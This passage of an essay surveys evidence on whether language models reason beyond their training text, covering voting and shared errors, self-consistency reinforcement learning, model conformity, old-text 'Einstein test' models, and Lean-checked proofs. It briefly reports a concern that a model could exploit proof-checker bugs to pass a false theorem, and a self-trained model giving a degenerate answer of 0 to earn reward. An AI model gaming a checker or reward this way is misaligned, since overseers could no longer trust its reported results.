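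None of the five rules consistently beat a single sample. Taking a simple majority raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% on factual questions but lowered it from 62.5% to 38.9% on common-sense questions. On the expert questions, doing the opposite of the "surprisingly popular" rule was right 80% of the time.

Some of these results are weak evidence about voting. The expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, whose makers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, so a wrong majority was likely. On future events, the models did no better than chance, and voting doesn't help when each voter is right half the time, even if their errors are independent. The tests were also small, with 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind, so they could easily have missed a gain of five points. All the questions had two possible answers, and the tests included no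 closed commercial models.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked each model what percentage of language models would answer "yes". These predictions closely followed the actual votes, while the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. The researchers conclude that models predict one another better than they identify the truth. Sceptics would expect this of systems trained to predict what people write, but a model could also predict the other models' answers well just by answering the question itself and assuming they would agree.

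### How often models share mistakes

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models gave the same wrong answer on 53% of the mathematics benchmark questions that more than one model got wrong. Mathematics problems have many possible wrong answers, so models that err independently should rarely give the same one.

They then tested whether models agree when there is no correct answer, by showing them 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and telling them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two models that chose each letter equally often, 0.35 would mean agreeing on 51% of strings instead of 25%. Shared facts can't explain this, but shared habits could, such as choosing B when the string contains a capital B. The experiment doesn't show how much such habits affect agreement on questions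 that have a correct answer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two good models would then agree on a right answer that was marked wrong.

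Closed models share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To estimate how many independent voters the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges like these could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, against 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. Unanimity was still good evidence, since the majority was right only 72% of the time overall. However, "right" here meant matching the majority of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models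 were right and most people weren't.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how well a vote works. In this example, models A, B and C answer four yes-or-no questions:

| Question | Wrong in case 1 | Wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the correlation between any two models is zero. But the majority is right on three questions in case 1 and on only one in case 2.

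Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails on the same problem. All 67 models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems wrong. No vote among them could therefore have scored above 94.8%, and even that score would require knowing which model to trust on each problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that 98.4% of its questions were answered correctly by at least one of them. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

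### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses majority votes, rather than supplied solutions, to train models. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, samples 64 answers to each test problem and treats the most common one as correct. It gives one point to each answer that matches and none to the rest.

This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics competition problems from 12.9% to 40.2%. After training, a typical answer was more accurate than the original model's majority answer. On graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

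Zuo and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the model's errors being scattered across many different answers. At the start of training on the competition problems, the majority answer was right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and a model's ten answers contain one 15, three 12s and six other numbers. The six other numbers correctly get no reward, so six of the ten rewards are right, but training on this problem reinforces only 12. Scattered errors therefore limit the damage from a wrong majority without teaching the model the right answer to that problem. The improvement presumably comes from problems where the majority is right, through skills that carry over to other problems. Training on one benchmark did improve results on the others.

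For a single problem, *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding a model for matching its majority answer pushes the probability of its most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this effect on individual problems in three small models. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy dropped on 21.6% that the models could initially solve. Average scores still rose because the models became more reliable on problems they already tended to get right. The drops in accuracy were concentrated in the weaker models. Once a wrong answer had been the majority answer for long enough, the models rarely returned to the right one.

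With longer training, a model's answers can stop depending on the question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models first improved, then began giving nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that was asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It received the full reward because all its other samples also ended in 0.

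### When models confer

A model that sees other models' answers may correct a mistake, but it can also abandon a correct answer. Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, had models answer multiple-choice questions, showed them how other models had voted, and let them answer again. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly said that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched to the reverse after seeing that three peers had chosen it.

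A filter that blocks harmful changes like this one and keeps helpful ones would have to identify right answers, because a change is harmful exactly when the original answer was right. Hu tried stated confidence, output probabilities and probes of the models' internal states as signals of correctness. The best signal for each model and question set ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64% to 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

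In larger groups, whether the final consensus was right depended mainly on how many models started with the right answer. On hard TruthfulQA questions, where most models started with a wrong answer, the consensus was right at most 32% of the time. On questions where most started with the right answer, it was right at least 71% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 made no difference, and groups of different models scored below their best member.

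These experiments were small and mostly used models from the same family. The models also saw only votes, without arguments whose steps they could check, so the results are better evidence about conformity than about debate.

### What would make agreement informative

Agreement supports a claim if the models are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose two models each accept 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Dividing the chance that both accept a true claim by the chance that both accept a false one gives the factor by which their agreement should raise the odds that the claim is true:

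| Correlation between errors | Both accept a true claim | Both accept a false claim | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 1% | 81 |
| 0.3 | 83.7% | 3.7% | 23 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 |

If the models share every error, the second model adds no evidence, since one model alone would also give a factor of 9. Where a misconception is popular, both models may be more likely to accept the false claim than the true one. In that case the factor is below 1, and their agreement is evidence against the claim.

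Choosing models from different companies may not make their agreement much better evidence of truth. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used probes to read true-or-false verdicts from 15 open models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Accuracy also matters, because a more unusual model may make more mistakes.

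Gorbett and colleagues also use contradictions to find some shared errors without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger, they must share at least one mistake. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers don't contradict each other.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest training models on separate data or with different objectives, or adding a verifier. For the invented river, one model could learn only from ferry timetables and another only from harvest records. If both concluded that it floods in spring, their agreement would be stronger evidence than agreement between two models trained on the same histories, because a misprint in the timetables wouldn't affect the harvest records. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the conference version of the voting study,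 adds that agreement may still be useful as a warning that a question needs checking, for example by looking up evidence. That evidence has to be independent too, because if five models run the same web search and read the same mistaken page, their agreement adds nothing to the evidence on that page.

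## Whether models reach results that no text contained

A correct result that appears in no text is evidence that a model does more than repeat its training text. Agreement among models can't show this. Researchers look for such results by training a model only on text from before a discovery and testing whether it makes the discovery itself, or by giving a current model a problem that nobody has solved.

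### Models that have read only old text

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers call this kind of experiment an Einstein test. Several teams have begun to build models for it, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, who summarises reporting from the journal *Nature*. (The Chinese title asks whether AI can make breakthroughs like Einstein's.)

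One of these models is Machina Mirabilis, which has 3.3 billion parameters. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then described observations that had led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, and asked the model to explain them. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but doesn't make them faster, whereas light of a higher frequency does. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in packets:

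energy of the fastest electrons = h × frequency − energy needed to leave the metal

where h is a constant that Max Planck had introduced in 1900.

One answer from Machina Mirabilis described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which sounds close to Einstein's packets of light. But most of its answers failed. They imitated the language of old physics books without explaining how the observations were related.

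The answer about pulses may not have been a discovery either. Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and in 1897 George Stokes explained the newly discovered X-rays as a succession of independent pulses, so the model could have read both ideas. The new part of Einstein's explanation was that a packet's energy depends on the light's frequency, which the word "pulses" doesn't imply.

The model also had help. Hla gave it the thought experiment of a person in a closed lift who can't tell whether gravity is pulling her down or the lift is accelerating upwards. Einstein started from this idea in 1907 on his way to general relativity, so Hla had already given the model a good part of the discovery. The later stages of Machina Mirabilis's training also used modern language models, which could have passed on some twentieth-century physics.

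But the failures don't tell us much about larger models. Developers train current models on trillions of words, and 22 billion tokens is about a hundredth of that or less. The test was also hard enough that almost every physicist alive in 1900 would have failed it.

Nick Levine and colleagues chose a later cutoff for talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that they trained on text from before 1931. Comparing it with a twin trained on modern text can help separate the effect of old text from the effect of a small network. The team wanted to see whether talkie could predict later scientific results, but it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. Later text can get into the training data because collections of old text contain wrong dates, and digitising them introduces further errors. Even a small amount could spoil an Einstein test. If 0.001% of Hla's 22 billion tokens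 came from misdated books, that would be 220,000 tokens, enough for an introductory textbook on relativity.

A later cutoff gives a model more text to learn from but leaves it less to discover. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the argument about the lift and a first calculation of how gravity bends light, so the model Hassabis imagined would have much of Einstein's reasoning in its training text.

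Another approach is to disguise the discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite famous results as puzzles without the technical vocabulary and ask current models to reconstruct the solutions. This avoids having to train a model on old text, but a model that has read about the discovery may still recognise it. Testing models on unsolved problems avoids this risk, provided someone can tell when a model has solved one.

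### Training on problems that a program can check

Mathematics is well suited to this because a program can often check a solution that no person has seen. Developers also use such programs during post-training:

1. They give the model a problem, such as a sum with a known answer or a statement to prove.
2. The model writes several attempts.
3. A program checks each attempt and gives it 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
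4. Training raises the probability of attempts that scored above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of the rest.

In a common version of step 4, the weight of each attempt is its score minus the average score. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has a weight of +0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has only a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve occasionally. As the model improves, it can learn from harder problems, and the procedure does not require anyone to have written down solutions to them.

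Rewarding answers that a program has checked is different from rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. When a model answered 15 once and 12 three times, a majority vote reinforced 12. A program that checks against the correct answer, 15, would reinforce the one correct attempt, even if most people also make the mistake that leads to 12. The sceptics' fourth step, that nothing in the loss rewards a model for deriving consequences, is true of pretraining but not of this kind of post-training.

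The reward is only as reliable as the check it is based on, so a program that checks only the final number will also reward faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Checking every step of a proof avoids this problem.

The historian Benjamin Breen thinks this explains where models do best. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (Breen, 2026), he lists conditions that make a problem suitable for a model, and the most important is that a possible solution "can be clearly proven or disproven".

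### What Lean certifies

Mathematicians usually leave out steps that their readers can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, so a computer can check it against the rules of logic. The most popular program for this among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean users share a library called Mathlib, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

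Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. Hales recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. The AI was mostly translating known mathematics into formal language, since Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s and many texts explain his proof.

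Lean certifies that a statement follows from the axioms. If a user adds "All birds can fly" and "Penguins are birds" as axioms, Lean will accept a proof that penguins can fly. It also can't tell whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but someone might write it in Lean like this:

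for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. People would notice the mistake when nobody could prove the statement.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because a proof of it will pass. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out "prime" and asked only for two whole numbers, the proof would take a line or two, and Lean would correctly accept it, even though it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

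What Lean has checked can differ from what a paper claims, and this is a problem in practice. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had produced, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which algebraists had been trying to settle since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a paper and a Lean file side by side might still assume that the file verified the paper.

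Reading the statement can also be hard. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. This is reasonable evidence, because a wrong definition of one group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

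### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and it places all of the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line. One consequence is a tight limit on how irregular the primes can be. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below a number x, and if the hypothesis is true, the error for all but small x is less than

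√x × log x / (8π)

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and this limit keeps the estimate within about 1.1 million, or 0.003%, of the exact count.

There was no paper to read. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. The next day the people who maintain Lean and its library certified both the statement and the proof. Their announcement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), goes through four checks that Buzzard had recommended a week earlier:

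- *The statement is right.* Mathlib already contained the Riemann hypothesis as a formal statement, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Alpöge and Claude therefore didn't have to write their own version, which might have been too easy.
- *The code compiles.* Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same file.
- *The code proves that statement.* Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
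- *The proof is valid.* Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Lean also lets users add their own axioms, so anyone could prove the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked for this and found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Riemann hypothesis is therefore not one of the truths that, by Gödel's theorem, these axioms cannot prove.

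People contributed more than the question. By Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore good evidence that a model can contribute a correct idea that no text contained, though it is poor evidence of what a model can do alone.

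### Proofs that nobody had written down

The Riemann hypothesis isn't the only case. Hales notes that OpenAI announced a theorem about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, with a formal proof in Lean. The Lean code for OpenAI's paper on Lech's conjecture does cover the corollary, and Buzzard calls even that "already an impressive achievement". Seven weeks before the Riemann proof, he wrote in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026) that language models were solving hard problems that people could not.

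These results can't have come from a consensus, because there was none about how to prove them. Collins and Thorne attribute a chatbot's later success on the Monty Hall puzzle to new writing about it or corrections by developers, but neither can explain these results, because nobody had the answers. The strong sceptical conclusion, that a model trained on text can't reliably work out what follows from a consistent set of claims, is therefore false for mathematics.

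A sceptic might reply that the models only recombined what they had read. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan said something similar about an earlier result from May 2026, in which AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. According to 张, Mullainathan called it real conceptual progress because the AI had introduced some small new abstractions, but thought that it had still combined ideas from the mathematical literature. That description seems fair, but it also fits most of what mathematicians do. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, which textbooks state, but no text contained the derivation, and finding it is the hard part. The model in the Erdős case also didn't follow the opinion it had read, since the best-known opinion was that the conjecture was true.

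### How much credit belongs to the checker

Another reply is to accept the proofs but credit Lean. On this view, the model still produces plausible text, and the checker rejects everything that isn't true.

A checker is of little use on plausible text unless some of it is right. A program could pass every possible string to Lean, as the theorem-listing program does for Peano arithmetic. But with 100 characters to choose from, there are 10^2000 strings of 1,000 characters, which is only a page or so of code. Lean would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the longer strings, but the search would never reach it. The model has to narrow the search enormously, mostly by being right.

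Yet the checker was probably indispensable for a proof this long. A writer who made an average of one mistake per million lines would have a chance of e^−17, or about one in 24 million, of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. Lean points out each error so that the model can repair it. It might be fairer to credit the model with the ideas and most of the steps, and Lean with making it possible to assemble them without a fatal error.

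The best way to determine how much the model contributes is to look at work that has not been run through a proof checker. Several sources of evidence suggest that this work is often right, though they measure different things.

The first comes from the roughly 400 papers in OpenAI's release that had no Lean code. By 12 November, Xena reports, three had been retracted because of a sign error. That is less than 1%, but it is a minimum, because five weeks isn't long enough for mathematicians to read hundreds of papers. If they had carefully read only a tenth of them, three retractions would suggest an error rate of 7% or 8%. OpenAI also chose which results to release, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model's first attempt at a proof is right.

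Unpublished physics problems give a cleaner measurement. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for results they had worked out but never published. Each problem would take a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that the best models were solving about 60% of them by September 2026, and that GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of the finished set. No text on the internet contained the answers, and the models worked on their own. The problems were probably tidier than most research, since the contributors already knew each one had a solution.

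Answer keys can also make models look worse than they are. Researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that six physics benchmarks had counted as wrong and found that only 12 were real physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Most of the problems were in the tests, which contained mistakes and ambiguous definitions. After the researchers fixed the questions, scores that had been as low as 30% rose to as much as 94%. The models were often right where the written answer was wrong. Since the researchers looked only at answers marked wrong, they would have missed any wrong answers marked right because of a faulty key.

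Human readers, rather than Lean, have checked some new proofs. In early 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve an Erdős problem that had been open for 60 years. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) credits the AI with the main logical breakthrough, which leading mathematicians then verified. They did the work of journal referees, who check theorems but don't get credit for proving them.

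Mathematicians who use the models every day are more cautious. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, writes that the models still need considerable supervision. When one gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the flaw and then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as a vote, because their errors aren't independent. Price's success is compatible with Idrissi's caution, because a model that is right nine times out of ten is very good at mathematics but still too unreliable for a hundred-step proof that nobody checks.

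### Trusting the checker

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has checked in place of human readers, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this basically an appeal to authority. He wouldn't say that he *knows* OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. OpenAI's models took an average of three hours per result, so they can produce theorems much faster than Friedman can study them.

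His point about knowledge is a good one, but the authority here is unusually easy to test. A small program called the kernel has to check every Lean proof, and mathematicians who don't trust it can export the proof and check it with a kernel someone else wrote. Sutherland records that one such checker, nanoda, checked the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under 28 minutes.

The kernels do have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a spike in bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner hadn't seen a model do this unless asked to. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem if ordinary set theory is sound. It was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

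Agreement among these checkers is much stronger evidence than agreement among language models. Different people wrote the checkers in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, and a bug would matter only if it affected this particular proof. But all of them check the same formal statement, so if that statement were wrong, they would all certify the wrong theorem.

### From proofs to the world

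A proof can establish a fact about prime numbers because the axioms determine the numbers' properties. Nobody has such axioms for light, viruses or labour markets. Lean can check a physicist's derivation of a prediction, but only observation can check the assumptions behind it.

Einstein's work on light shows how a calculation can be consistent but wrong. In 1911 he calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1915, using his finished theory of general relativity, he got about 1.7 arcseconds. The two calculations start from different assumptions, and a proof checker could accept both. Photographs from the 1919 eclipse favoured the larger figure. If a model had been trained on everything written up to 1911, its training data would have included Einstein's paper with the wrong figure.

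Such a model would also need to come up with the new assumptions. Tom Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models can't. He builds on a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter, in which an arrow leads from experience up to a set of axioms, and further steps lead from the axioms down to predictions. The way down is deduction, which Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly manage if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions. The way up is a "jump". It isn't deduction, because axioms are the premises that deduction starts from. Zahavy argues that Einstein's jump wasn't generalisation from data either, because Einstein had so few relevant observations. He concludes that language models lack a mechanism for the jump, and suggests that world models which obey physics could provide one.

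The distinction is useful, but Zahavy's conclusion is stronger than his case study supports. Einstein had more than observations to start from, because the accepted theories contradicted each other. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity allows nothing to travel faster than light. A reader of the physics journals could discover that contradiction by reasoning, and looking for a way to resolve it was a large part of Einstein's work. Mathematicians also have to invent new concepts to reach a proof, as Mullainathan thinks the AI did on a small scale in May. We don't yet know whether a model can make a larger jump, and the old-text models are too small and too contaminated for us to tell from them. The network that predicted orbits without finding Newton's law gives Zahavy's view some support.

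Some answers about the world can be checked almost as reliably as Lean checks a proof. Breen has used current models to work on seventeenth-century letters. If a letter is in code, a proposed key is easy to test because the wrong key produces gibberish. He expects historians who work with these models to make many advances, which he didn't expect a year earlier. But a decoded letter may still leave it unclear why its author wrote it.

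Most of science tests its claims by experiment, and experiments can be slow. Einstein had to wait four years for an eclipse that could test general relativity. Some teams are building systems in which an AI plans experiments, robots carry them out, and the AI revises its hypotheses based on the results. These systems will face the problem Cranmer described for reinforcement learning in physics, which is that a model that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts. A program can check millions of proofs, but physical experiments take much longer.
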